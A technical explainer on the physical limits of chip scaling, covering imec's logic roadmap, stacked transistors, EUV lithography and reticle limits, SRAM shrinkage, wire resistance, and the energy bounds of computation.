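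The table applies it to the 2026 roadmap from imec, which works on future nodes with the large chipmakers and their equipment suppliers. The dimensions come from Tom's Hardware, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Wiring tracks | Area per gate (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | 1 |
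| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

On these figures, logic becomes 3.2 times denser in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would make it 64 times denser over the same period.

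The measure excludes memory and analog circuits, which shrink more slowly than logic, and the gaps designers leave between cells when the wiring above is too crowded. It also doesn't cover speed or power. Real processes differ from imec's generic ones. The dense version of Intel's 18A, for example, has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 160 nm, so each gate takes up 8,000 nm², 26% more than in imec's N2.

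### Why cells get shorter while the gate pitch stalls

Between N2 and A3, the gate pitch contributes a factor of only 1.23 to density, while cell height contributes 2.64. The pitch is hard to shrink because it has to fit the gate, a metal contact and two insulating spacers. With a 15 nm gate, a 42 nm pitch leaves 27 nm for the contact and spacers. Shortening the gate increases leakage, thinning the spacers raises the capacitance between gate and contact, and shrinking the contact raises its resistance in inverse proportion to its area. Horiguchi and Tokei, who led transistor and wiring research at imec, already described contact resistance as an important concern around 2020.

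Cell height equals the number of parallel wires, or tracks, that fit across the cell, multiplied by their pitch, the distance from one wire to the next. At N2, six tracks at 22 nm make 132 nm. benb's summary of the 2025 roadmap, *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*, gives wire pitches of 21 nm for the next node and 18 nm for A10, which agree with the heights in the table. After A10 the implied pitch barely changes and is still 16 or 17 nm at A3. Nearly all of the further reduction in height comes from cutting the number of tracks from 5.5 to 3.

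Removing tracks from a cell leaves less room for its transistors. A conventional cell holds a row of p-type transistors and a row of n-type ones, with a gap between the rows and power wires along the edges. According to Horiguchi and Tokei, a six-track cell had room for two fins per transistor, but a five-track cell had room for only one, which could not carry enough current. Nanosheets eased this problem by stacking several channels on top of each other. Moving the power wires to the back of the chip frees more room.

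The forksheet narrows the gaps between transistors. In imec's original design, an insulating wall stood in the middle of the cell, between the n-type and p-type rows. According to imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, this proved hard to manufacture because the wall had to be only 8 to 10 nm thick and was built early, so every later etching step could thin it further. The wall also added capacitance, because about 90% of devices in real circuits share a gate between the n-type and p-type sides, and that gate had to pass over the wall.

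The revised design puts the wall at the edge of the cell, between transistors of the same type. Neighbouring cells share it, so it can be about 15 nm thick, and manufacturers can build it late in the process from ordinary silicon dioxide. The design also leaves a continuous strip of silicon while the source and drain grow. This strip helps the source and drain squeeze the channel, which makes charge move faster through p-type transistors. imec estimates that losing this strain reduces the drive current by 33%.

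In imec's simulations, A10 circuits need this forksheet just to match the speed of A14 and N2.

### Stacking one transistor on top of the other

A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, removes the gap between the two rows by placing the n-type transistor above the p-type one, or the other way round. An inverter then takes up little more room than a single transistor. In *Complementary Field-Effect Transistor (CFET) Demonstration at 48nm Gate Pitch*, Liao, Yang and colleagues at TSMC expect 1.5 to 2 times the density of a conventional layout at the same gate pitch. The gain falls short of doubling because the vertical wires joining the upper and lower transistors need space beside them. The roadmap's total gain from A10 to A3 is 2.1-fold, so stacking could provide most of it.

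In the monolithic method, manufacturers build both transistors in a single sequence on one wafer. TSMC's version starts with alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. The silicon layers will become the channels, and the silicon-germanium layers are temporary. One layer in the middle contains extra germanium, so a chemical can dissolve it while leaving the other layers in place.

The process then goes roughly as follows:

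1. Etch the layers into narrow stacks, and lay temporary gates across them.
2. Cut away the stack between the gates, and replace the germanium-rich middle layer with an insulator, which will separate the upper and lower devices.
3. Cover the sides of the upper sheets, and grow the p-type source and drain on the lower ones.
4. Deposit an insulator over these, etch it back to a precise depth, and grow the n-type source and drain on the upper sheets.
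5. Remove the temporary gates and the remaining silicon-germanium, then fill the space around the bare silicon sheets with gate insulator and metal.
6. Connect both levels to the wiring.

Every step has to work at the bottom of a deep, narrow trench, without damaging what is already there.

The test transistors that TSMC described in 2023 had gates about 15 nm long. Over 90% of them worked, with swings of 73 and 75 mV and a million times as much current when on as when off. They therefore controlled leakage as well as an ordinary nanosheet does. But TSMC measured the n-type and p-type devices on separate wafers, and a 90% yield is far below what a product needs. If failures were independent, only about one in 38,000 circuits of 100 such transistors would work.

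Intel had a working inverter with a 60 nm gate pitch in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and TSMC to Report on Next-Gen CFET Transistor Progress*. TSMC made one at 48 nm a year later, Lammers reported in Semiconductor Digest. At the VLSI Symposium in June 2026, Intel presented inverters at 45 nm that worked at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 V, and Samsung showed stacked transistors with three sheets each at 42 nm, the pitch that imec plans for A7 and A5. Both results are in the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). TSMC has also built a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters used to test speed, from about a thousand transistors, but an accelerator has a hundred million times as many.

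The lower transistor is harder to connect, and imec now reaches it from the back of the wafer. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes a new insulating layer under the source and drain that cut the resistance of this path from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres. Current rose fivefold, and the share of lower transistors that worked rose from 45% to 85%.

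The alternative is sequential stacking, in which manufacturers make the lower level of transistors, bond another wafer on top, and then make the upper level. Each step is simpler, but they have to do some steps twice. Flipping and bonding also distort the wafer, which makes the two levels hard to align. The heat needed to make the upper transistors can also ruin the lower ones. IBM has made a p-type transistor that survives more than 900 °C, which should help.

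In June 2026 IBM also announced "Nanostack", a 0.7 nm-class technology that uses two bonded wafers. *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* (Shilov, 2026) reports that IBM claims up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency than its own 2 nm technology. That 2 nm process was a research technology too, so the claimed gains are not relative to a chip on sale.

Smaller stacked cells do not automatically run faster, because narrower sheets carry less current and parts packed closer together have more unwanted capacitance. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports simulations in which A7 circuits match N2's speed only after gate capacitance is reduced. A5 also needs the forksheet wall, and A3 needs silicon cut along different crystal directions for the n-type and p-type channels, which raises current by up to 20%. The aim at each node is to keep speed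 constant without raising power density too much.

### How fine a pattern light can print

Manufacturers print these structures by lithography. A scanner projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a material that changes chemically where light strikes it. The narrowest line it can print in a regular pattern of equal lines and spaces is

resolution = k₁λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, is the sine of the widest angle at which light from the optics converges on the wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the illumination, the mask and the resist.

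A pattern of lines with pitch p splits light into separate beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. The optics must collect at least two beams to reproduce the lines. These beams can be no further apart than opposite edges of the aperture, so λ/p can be at most 2NA, and the smallest pitch is λ/(2NA). A line is half a pitch wide, or 0.25λ/NA at this limit, so the lowest possible k₁ for a single exposure is 0.25.

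The most advanced scanners, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious, 2026) gives their resolution as 13 nm at an NA of 0.33 and 8 nm at 0.55. Both correspond to a k₁ of about 0.32. The last row of the table assumes the same k₁ for "hyper-NA" scanners, which so far exist only on roadmaps.

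| EUV scanner | NA | Theoretical minimum pitch | Practical pitch in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33 | 20.5 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA | 0.55 | 12.3 nm | 16 nm |
| Hyper-NA | 0.75 | 9 nm | about 11.5 nm |

A standard EUV scanner can easily print a 42 nm gate pitch, so lithography isn't the reason gate pitch has stalled. The wires are harder to print, because N2's 22 nm wire pitch is already below what a standard scanner can comfortably manage in one exposure. Chipmakers can split such a layer between two masks, each with a coarser pattern, or use the first pattern as a template for a finer one. A high-NA scanner can print the layer in one exposure, and TrendForce's *imec Achieves Single-Patterning High-NA EUV Milestones, Appoints New CEO* (2025) reports a result at a 20 nm pitch. The roadmap has wire pitches of 12 to 16 nm at A3, so imec thinks hyper-NA may be necessary by then.

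A wider aperture also makes focusing harder. The range of heights over which the image stays sharp is proportional to λ/NA², so it shrinks by a factor of 2.8 when the NA rises from 0.33 to 0.55. The wafer must therefore be flatter and the resist thinner.

### Too few photons

Thin resist worsens another problem, the random arrival of photons. An EUV photon carries 92 eV, about 14 times as much as one from the older 193 nm scanners, so the same energy comes in far fewer photons. At a plausible dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons land on each square nanometre.

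If the resist absorbs a fifth of the photons that reach it, a square contact hole 13 nm wide absorbs about 690. The random variation is the square root of that number, which is 26 photons, or 3.8%. A hole 8 nm wide absorbs only about 260, with a variation of 6.2%. On a chip with a hundred billion 8 nm holes, around a hundred would by chance receive at least 37% less light than intended, and some might never open. The chemistry of the resist adds more randomness.

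Bringing the variation at 8 nm back to 3.8% requires about 2.6 times the dose, so the exposure takes 2.6 times as long with the same light source. Better resolution therefore reduces throughput even when the optics are perfect.

### The maximum size of a die

A scanner exposes one rectangular field at a time, and the largest field is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Chipmakers call this the reticle limit, because "reticle" is another word for the mask. The biggest accelerator dies come close to it. The die in Nvidia's H100, from 2022, measures 814 mm².

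High-NA EUV scanners halve the field, the area exposed at once. EUV masks are mirrors, and light strikes them about 6° from the perpendicular, so the incoming and reflected cones overlap unless each spreads less than 6° to either side. With optics that shrink the pattern fourfold, the spread at the mask is 4.7° for an NA of 0.33 but 7.9° for 0.55. ASML solved this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction, which reduces the spread in that direction to 3.9°. A mask of the same size then covers a field of only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

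Designers of large chips can split them into smaller dies, which are more likely to be free of fatal defects. Assuming 0.1 randomly distributed fatal defects per square centimetre, about 42% of 858 mm² dies would have none, compared with 65% of dies half that size. In practice, accelerator designers rescue many damaged dies by switching off the faulty parts. Chip designers can also stitch two exposures together, but the patterns have to line up almost perfectly at the seam. ASML and TSMC want to remove the restriction with masks twice as long. TSMC (2026) gives target dates of 2031 for a pilot line and 2033 for production.

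The reticle limit restricts the size of each die, but a package can be larger because it holds several dies. TSMC now makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory (TSMC, 2026). Package area would then grow 2.5-fold in about two years, much faster than transistor density, which rises 1.2-fold from N2 to A14. However, every added die also needs its own power and cooling.

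### Who uses high-NA scanners

Intel was the first to use high-NA scanners for logic in volume production. According to ASML (2026), Intel uses them to print selected layers of some Core Ultra Series 3 processors on its 18A process, with results that match or exceed those for comparable layers from standard EUV machines. The scanners evidently work in a factory, but they do not yet make the chip denser, because standard machines can also print these layers.

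TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) reports ten high-NA EUV lithography systems running at four customers, with three more on the way. SK hynix has one in a memory factory, and Samsung plans to use the technology for its 1 nm logic around 2030. TSMC will make its 1.4 nm-class A14 process without high-NA and start using it in volume production in 2030. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said the company does not need high-NA as long as its engineers keep finding alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology*.

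A rough calculation shows why chipmakers disagree about high-NA scanners. A high-NA scanner costs up to about $400 million, according to AnySilicon, which cites Reuters, and exposes 135 wafers an hour. If it runs 80% of the time for five years, depreciation comes to about $85 per wafer exposure. If a standard machine costs half as much and handles 230 wafers an hour, its depreciation is about $25 per exposure, or $50 for two and $100 for four. Repeated exposures also need extra masks, deposition and etching, which add cost and can introduce defects. High-NA is therefore hard to justify for a layer that needs only two standard exposures, but attractive for one that needs three or four.

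The calculation may still overstate the advantage of high-NA. The analyst Szeho Ng told Tom's Hardware that its stronger light source wears out optics and masks faster. Throughput should improve, however, as ASML plans to reach 180 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, and more than 210 in a faster mode. The half-size field also deters makers of large dies, and TechInsights, in *The Chip Insider*, expects it to slow and possibly limit adoption.

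### Why memory cells stopped shrinking

Much of a processor's area is static random-access memory (SRAM), which holds data next to the circuits that use it. The usual cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop of two inverters that keep each other's output steady, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write the bit. The table gives the area of TSMC's densest cell at several nodes. TSMC published most of these figures at conferences, and the N2 figure is an estimate.

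| Node | SRAM cell area (µm²) |
|---|---|
| 16 nm | 0.070 |
| N7 | 0.027 |
| N5 | 0.021 |
| N3E | 0.021 |
| N2 | about 0.0175 |

The SRAM cell did not shrink from N5 to N3E, while TSMC said logic became about 1.6 times as dense. Many of the methods that shrink logic don't work on SRAM. The densest SRAM cells already used one fin per transistor, so designers couldn't remove any more, and the cells' layout had long been as tight as the manufacturing rules allowed.

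The transistors in an SRAM cell also have to match, because their relative strengths determine whether the cell keeps its bit when read and changes it when written. Random differences in threshold voltage grow as transistors get smaller, roughly as one over the square root of gate area. A chip with 100 megabytes of SRAM has about 800 million cells, so even a fault that affects one cell in a billion would appear on more than half of such chips. Designers can add spare rows, and circuits that help with reading and writing, but these also take up area.

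Nanosheets have let memory cells shrink somewhat again, because the gate controls the channel better and designers can choose the width of the sheets. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, TSMC presented a 2 nm memory block that stores 37.4 megabits per square millimetre. Each bit takes up 0.027 µm², including about a third for supporting circuits. imec calculates that the forksheet will make an A10 memory cell 22% smaller than an A14 one, and TSMC expects CFETs to shrink memory cells about as much as they shrink logic.

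A whole chip can shrink much less than its logic if its other circuits stay the same size. TSMC bases its mixed density figures on a chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If the logic doubled in density and nothing else shrank, that chip would still need 75% of its former area, so its overall density would be only 1.33 times as high. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes one solution: making the cache memory on a cheaper, older process and stacking it on the logic.

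### What a new node delivers, and what it costs

Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, advertise each node by how much faster it runs at the same power or how much less power it uses at the same speed. A customer can have either gain in full, or part of each. The figures here are TSMC's, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* collects most of those for A16 and A14.

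| Comparison | More speed at the same power | Or less power at the same speed | Density | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 over N3E | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.15× | late 2025 |
| A16 over N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | 1.07–1.10× | late 2026 |
| A14 over N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.2× | 2028 |

N2P is an improved N2, and A16 is essentially N2P with power delivered from the back of the chip. TSMC tested A16 on an ARM processor core, so the gains may be larger or smaller for an accelerator full of multipliers. For A14, TSMC (2025) claims an increase of "more than 20%" in logic density, which agrees with the factor of 1.22 in imec's roadmap. A13, due in 2029, saves only another 6% of area.

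Energy efficiency matters most for a cluster with a fixed power supply. A14 uses 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, which gives 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations per joule. Under Dennard scaling, one 0.7× shrink gave 2.9 times as many. A14 arrives about three years after N2, so the efficiency gain from the node is 10 to 13% a year. Any faster gain has to come from chip design and how developers use the chip.

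A 20% rise in density lowers the cost per transistor only if a finished wafer costs less than 20% more. Foundries do not publish their prices. Trade-press reports in 2025 put an N2 wafer at about $30,000, but their figures for N3 ranged from about $20,000 to $27,000. At 1.15 times the density of N3, N2's cost per transistor would be between 30% higher and 3% lower, if the same share of chips work. The cost has probably not fallen much, and it may have risen. Moore's original argument was about the cheapest way to make a component, and in that sense his law has held up worse than transistor counts suggest.

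A more expensive transistor can still pay for itself if it saves enough electricity or lets a buyer do more computing with a limited power supply. AI developers may accept prices that makers of cheaper electronics would refuse.

### How earlier roadmaps turned out

The later rows of imec's table depend on devices that nobody has manufactured in volume, and imec's forecasts for such devices have been unreliable. Around 2020, Horiguchi and Tokei presented the forksheet as a way to reach the 2 nm node. Chipmakers have instead reached 2 nm with ordinary nanosheets, and imec now places the forksheet at A10. imec has also relaxed its target cell height for A10, from 90 nm in 2025 to 98 nm a year later.

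Dates for the CFET have moved even more. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* reported in 2022 that imec expected it around 2032. The 2023 roadmap moved the date to 2028, the 2025 version to 2031, and the mid-2026 version to 2033. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that commercial use would not come until the A5 generation in 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese news report. No manufacturer has announced a production date.

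Predictions made a few years ahead were more accurate. imec expected nanosheets at the 2 nm node in 2024. Intel cancelled the process it had planned for that year, but both Intel and TSMC started producing nanosheet chips in 2025. In February 2023, imec expected high-NA scanners to be used in volume production in 2025 or 2026, and Intel has just about met that date. imec also thought chipmakers would need these scanners to go beyond 2 nm, but TSMC's plans for A14 show that standard scanners can do so too.

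The same 2023 roadmap scheduled a new node every two to two and a half years and reached A2 in 2036. The current roadmap reaches A2 in 2041, so the date has slipped five years in little more than three years. A14 and perhaps A10 are close enough to plan around, but later dates are targets. If A3 arrives in 2041 instead of 2038, logic density will double about every nine years instead of every seven.

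## Wires inside the chip and the lowest energy a calculation can take

Denser cells need narrower wires. The finest wires at N2 are about 11 nm wide, half of their 22 nm pitch, and on imec's roadmap they narrow to between 6 and 8 nm at A3. Wires this thin have enough resistance to slow signals down. Wires also use much of a chip's energy, because every signal has to charge the wire it travels along. Any estimate of how efficient ordinary chips can become therefore has to include the energy used by wires.

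### Why thin wires conduct badly

The resistance of a wire is R = ρL/A, where L is its length, A its cross-section and ρ the resistivity of the metal. Shrinking the width and height to 0.7 of their former size halves A, so each micrometre of wire has twice the resistance. In wide wires ρ is constant for a given metal, but in very narrow ones it also rises.

An electron in copper travels about 39 nm on average before something deflects it, a distance known as the mean free path. In a narrower wire, electrons often hit the walls first, and a rough wall sends them off in random directions. They also scatter at the boundaries between crystal grains, which tend to be smaller in thinner metal. Soulié, Sankaran and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Alternative Metals for Advanced Interconnects*, set out the standard formulas for both effects. For a film of thickness h with completely rough surfaces,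 the surface effect alone comes to roughly

ρ ≈ ρ₀(1 + 3λ/8h)

where ρ₀ is the resistivity of a thick piece of the metal and λ is the mean free path. A copper film 10 nm thick has about 2.5 times the normal resistivity by this formula. A wire also has side walls and many grain boundaries, and Maeng and Lee (2026), in *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials*, put the total increase at about tenfold for copper 10 nm wide.

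Copper fills only part of each wire's trench, because manufacturers first coat the trench with a barrier layer and an adhesive liner, both of which conduct poorly. The barrier stops copper atoms from drifting into the surrounding insulator, where they can short-circuit neighbouring wires. Soulié and colleagues say the layers' combined thickness cannot go below 2 to 3 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?* cites Samsung researchers who consider 3 to 4 nm the minimum for the barrier. Because the barrier lines both sides of the trench, that leaves only 2 to 4 nm of copper in a 10 nm line.

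In a trench 11 nm wide and 20 nm deep, with a 2 nm coating on its sides and bottom, copper occupies 57% of the cross-section. If the trench held only copper with its normal resistivity, each micrometre of wire would have a resistance of 76 ohms. With the coating and ten times the normal resistivity, the resistance is about 1,300 ohms.

### How resistance delays a signal

To raise the voltage at the far end of a wire, charge has to flow along it and fill its capacitance. Let r be the resistance and c the capacitance per unit length. The charge for a short piece dx, at distance x from the transistor driving the wire, passes through a resistance rx and adds a delay of rx · c dx. Adding up the pieces gives the RC delay:

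delay ≈ ∫₀ᴸ rxc dx = ½rcL²

Doubling the length therefore makes the signal take four times as long. The capacitance of on-chip wires is about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that it stayed near that value in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. At a wire resistance of 1,300 ohms per micrometre, a signal takes 13 picoseconds to travel 10 micrometres and 1.3 nanoseconds, or more than two clock cycles on Nvidia's H100, to travel 100 micrometres.

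Shrinking a circuit doesn't shorten these delays. If every dimension falls to 0.7 of its previous value, r doubles and L² halves, so the delay of a local wire stays the same even if resistivity does not rise. Under Dennard scaling, transistor delay would have fallen by the same factor as the dimensions. A wire that crosses the whole die stays the same length, so its delay doubles.

Chip designers therefore keep the thinnest wires short and send signals over longer distances through thicker wires in the upper layers. A copper wire 500 nm wide and 500 nm tall has a resistance of only 0.07 ohms per micrometre and carries a signal one centimetre in about 0.7 nanoseconds, but few wires that size fit on a chip.

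Designers also break up long wires with repeaters, which are inverters or pairs of inverters that restore the signal. With N equal segments and a delay t in each repeater, the total delay is

rcL²/(2N) + Nt

The total delay is smallest when N = L√(rc/2t), where it equals L√(2rct). With that many repeaters, delay grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of its square. A 1 mm wire with a resistance of 10 ohms per micrometre has a delay of 1 nanosecond without repeaters and 0.2 nanoseconds with ten repeaters that take 10 picoseconds each. Repeaters take up area and use energy, so designers often accept somewhat slower wires with fewer repeaters.

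### Replacing copper

IBM introduced copper wiring in 1997 to replace aluminium, and *Materials Quest for Advanced Interconnect Metallization in Integrated Circuits* cites a reduction in wiring resistance of up to 45%. The main candidates to replace copper in the narrowest wires are ruthenium and molybdenum, which conduct worse than copper in bulk but have shorter electron mean free paths.

Surfaces and grain boundaries add resistivity in proportion to ρ₀λ, the product of a metal's bulk resistivity and its electron mean free path, so a low product is desirable (*Epitaxial metals for interconnects beyond Cu*, 2020). The mean free path for ruthenium comes from *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026), and the molybdenum values come from Soulié and colleagues.

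| Metal | Bulk resistivity (µΩ·cm) | Mean free path (nm) | Product ρ₀λ (10⁻¹⁶ Ω·m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.7 | 39 | 6.6 |
| Molybdenum | 5.3 | 11.2 | 5.9 |
| Ruthenium | about 7.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The products differ by less than a quarter, so a shorter mean free path alone would not justify giving up copper. Ruthenium and molybdenum gain more from needing little or no barrier, which lets them fill nearly the whole width of the line. Semiconductor Engineering reports that ruthenium conducts better than copper in lines 17 nm wide or less, but that copper will almost certainly remain the best choice for lines wider than 20 nm.

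Ruthenium also allows taller wires. Manufacturers have no practical way to etch copper, so they cut trenches in the insulator and fill them with the metal, but they can deposit ruthenium as a film and etch the wires out of it. Today's copper lines are about 1.6 times as tall as they are wide. imec's *The promise of semi-damascene for future interconnects* proposes starting with a height-to-width ratio of 2 and eventually reaching 6. Taller neighbouring wires have more capacitance between them, so imec would leave air gaps between the wires instead of solid insulator.

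imec's best published result at a 16 nm pitch (2025) is an average of 656 ohms per micrometre in ruthenium lines 8 nm wide, half the resistance estimated above for a wider copper line. Only 40% of the test structures met the resistance target, compared with 90% or more at pitches of 18 to 22 nm. *Two-metal-level semi-damascene interconnect with variable width bottom metal* (2025) reports about 240 ohms per micrometre at an 18 nm pitch for lines six times as tall as they are wide. If those lines were 9 nm wide, their resistivity was only about 1.5 times that of bulk ruthenium. But just 30% of these structures passed the test for leakage between neighbouring lines.

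In 2024 imec expected ruthenium to enter production at the A10 or A7 node. Manufacturers could use it sooner in vias, the small vertical plugs between wiring layers. Horiguchi and Tokei describe a ruthenium, tungsten or molybdenum via that touches the copper line above it with no barrier in between, which lowers the resistance of the joint.

Other researchers are trying to improve the coating or the crystals. *The Impact of TaS2-Augmented Interconnects on Circuit Performance* (2024) describes a single thin layer that could replace both barrier and liner and reduce line resistance by up to 58% at the 5 nm node, although it may raise the resistance of vias. A Korean news report, *반도체 배선 저항 45% 뚝* (김, 2026), describes a method that lowers resistance by 45% by using traces of carbon to line up metal crystals on an insulator. Maeng and Lee screened 551 cobalt compounds by computer and picked out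 13, some of which are toxic or radioactive. Such gains could offset a generation or two of shrinking. According to Soulié and colleagues, new metals can outperform copper in narrow lines but cannot reverse the rise in resistance per micrometre.

### Arithmetic is cheap and moving data is not

Resistance slows a signal but does not change the energy needed to charge the wire, CV². At 0.7 V, charging each micrometre of wire takes about 0.1 femtojoules. With random data, a wire goes from 0 to 1 in about a quarter of cycles, so sending a bit across a 26 mm die takes 0.64 picojoules (pJ) on average. This agrees with the 0.6 pJ in a list of energy figures collected by Ho and colleagues. They give about 0.15 pJ for a whole 16-bit arithmetic operation.

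Fetching data from memory takes much more energy. *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a version of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside an accelerator. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1,300 pJ per 64 bits for DDR, the ordinary memory on a circuit board. The table converts these figures to the energy for one 16-bit number. The figures come from different chips and years, so only the large ratios between them are meaningful.

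| Action | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
| Sending a 16-bit number across the die | 10 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from HBM3e | 55 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from DDR | 325 |

Smaller transistors have widened the gap between the energy used for computation and for memory access. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* reports that the energy of a 32-bit operation fell from 3.7 pJ at 45 nm to 1.31 pJ at 7 nm, while the energy figure for DDR did not change. HBM saves energy mainly by being closer to the processor. In the energy model in *RPU*, opening a row of memory cells and crossing the interface between chips together take only 0.43 pJ per bit. Most of the remaining energy is used to move the bit across the memory die, at 0.2 pJ per millimetre, and down through the stack.

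One read from HBM therefore uses as much energy as about 370 operations, so efficiency depends on how often the chip reuses each number. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, so each number in a large matrix can be reused many times. But large matrices don't fit in on-chip memory, so the chip has to work in blocks and read some numbers repeatedly. The operations it can perform per number read grow only with the square root of on-chip memory. Doubling reuse therefore takes four times as much SRAM, and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking.

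When a chip generates text for a single user, it reads each parameter of the model to do just one multiplication and one addition, so the memory uses about 180 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Operators reduce this ratio by processing many users' requests together, so that one read serves all of them. Even then, memory running at 8 terabytes per second, the top of the range given for HBM3e accelerators in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), still draws about 220 W.

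Computing inside the memory chips would avoid most of the distance data has to travel, but the chip would still have to read the memory cells. In *Sangam* (2025), a simulated design of this kind still used 80 to 95% of its energy to open and read rows of cells.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was a 0 or a 1, so two possible states become one and the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, and therefore to receive heat of at least

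E = kT ln 2

At 300 K, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, kT ln 2, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J. In 2012, physicists in Lyon and their colleagues tested this bound with a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two positions. As they erased its position more slowly, the heat released fell towards kT ln 2. Potapov (2026) points out in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* that the bound assumes an infinitely slow process and so understates the minimum energy for a working computer.

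Reliability raises the minimum much further. If an energy barrier E separates the two states of a switch, thermal motion carries the switch over it with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT) per attempt. For a barrier of kT ln 2 this is one half, so the switch is useless. Suppose an accelerator has 10¹¹ transistors and a tenth of them switch in each cycle at 1 GHz. Together they switch about 3 × 10²⁶ times a year. Limiting errors to one a year requires a barrier of about 61kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, nearly 90 times Landauer's bound.

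According to the list from Ho and colleagues, real logic gates use at least 10⁻¹⁶ J each time they switch, about 35,000 times Landauer's bound. Ordinary chips therefore reach other limits long before this one.

### A model of the most efficient chip

Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule a CMOS processor could ever perform. They add the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

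E = Q_S·N_T + C_L·L·N·V²

E is the energy of one operation on 4-bit numbers. Q_S is the heat released when a transistor switches, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch per operation. In the wire term, C_L is the capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires charged, and V is the supply voltage. Each quantity is given a range that an extremely well-optimised chip might achieve.

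| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q_S | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier estimates of the minimum for a switch |
| N_T and N | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with little or much overhead |
| C_L | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | From a tenth of today's value up to today's value |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times a gate pitch of 2.5 to 38 nm |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Low-voltage research and an industry roadmap |

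A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in a typical cycle, 30 switch per cycle. The upper figure of 3,000 is for ten times as many transistors, all switching, with the extra ones used to control the multiplier and make it fast and reliable. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, while a simple 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves such operations, it uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the simple multiplier would.

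Because the ranges are so wide, Ho and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each quantity, calculates E, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of possible limits. It draws values uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a value of N between 30 and 300 is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. The quantities may also depend on each other in unknown ways, so the simulation includes random correlations, which widen the distribution.

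The simulation results have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Using the geometric midpoint of every range gives 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J for the transistors and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J for the wires, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The simulation gives a lower figure because the total energy is large whenever either term is large. The published range for the wire term alone appears to contain an error, since it matches a calculation with V instead of V². This does not seem to affect the main result, as an approximate recalculation with V² gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

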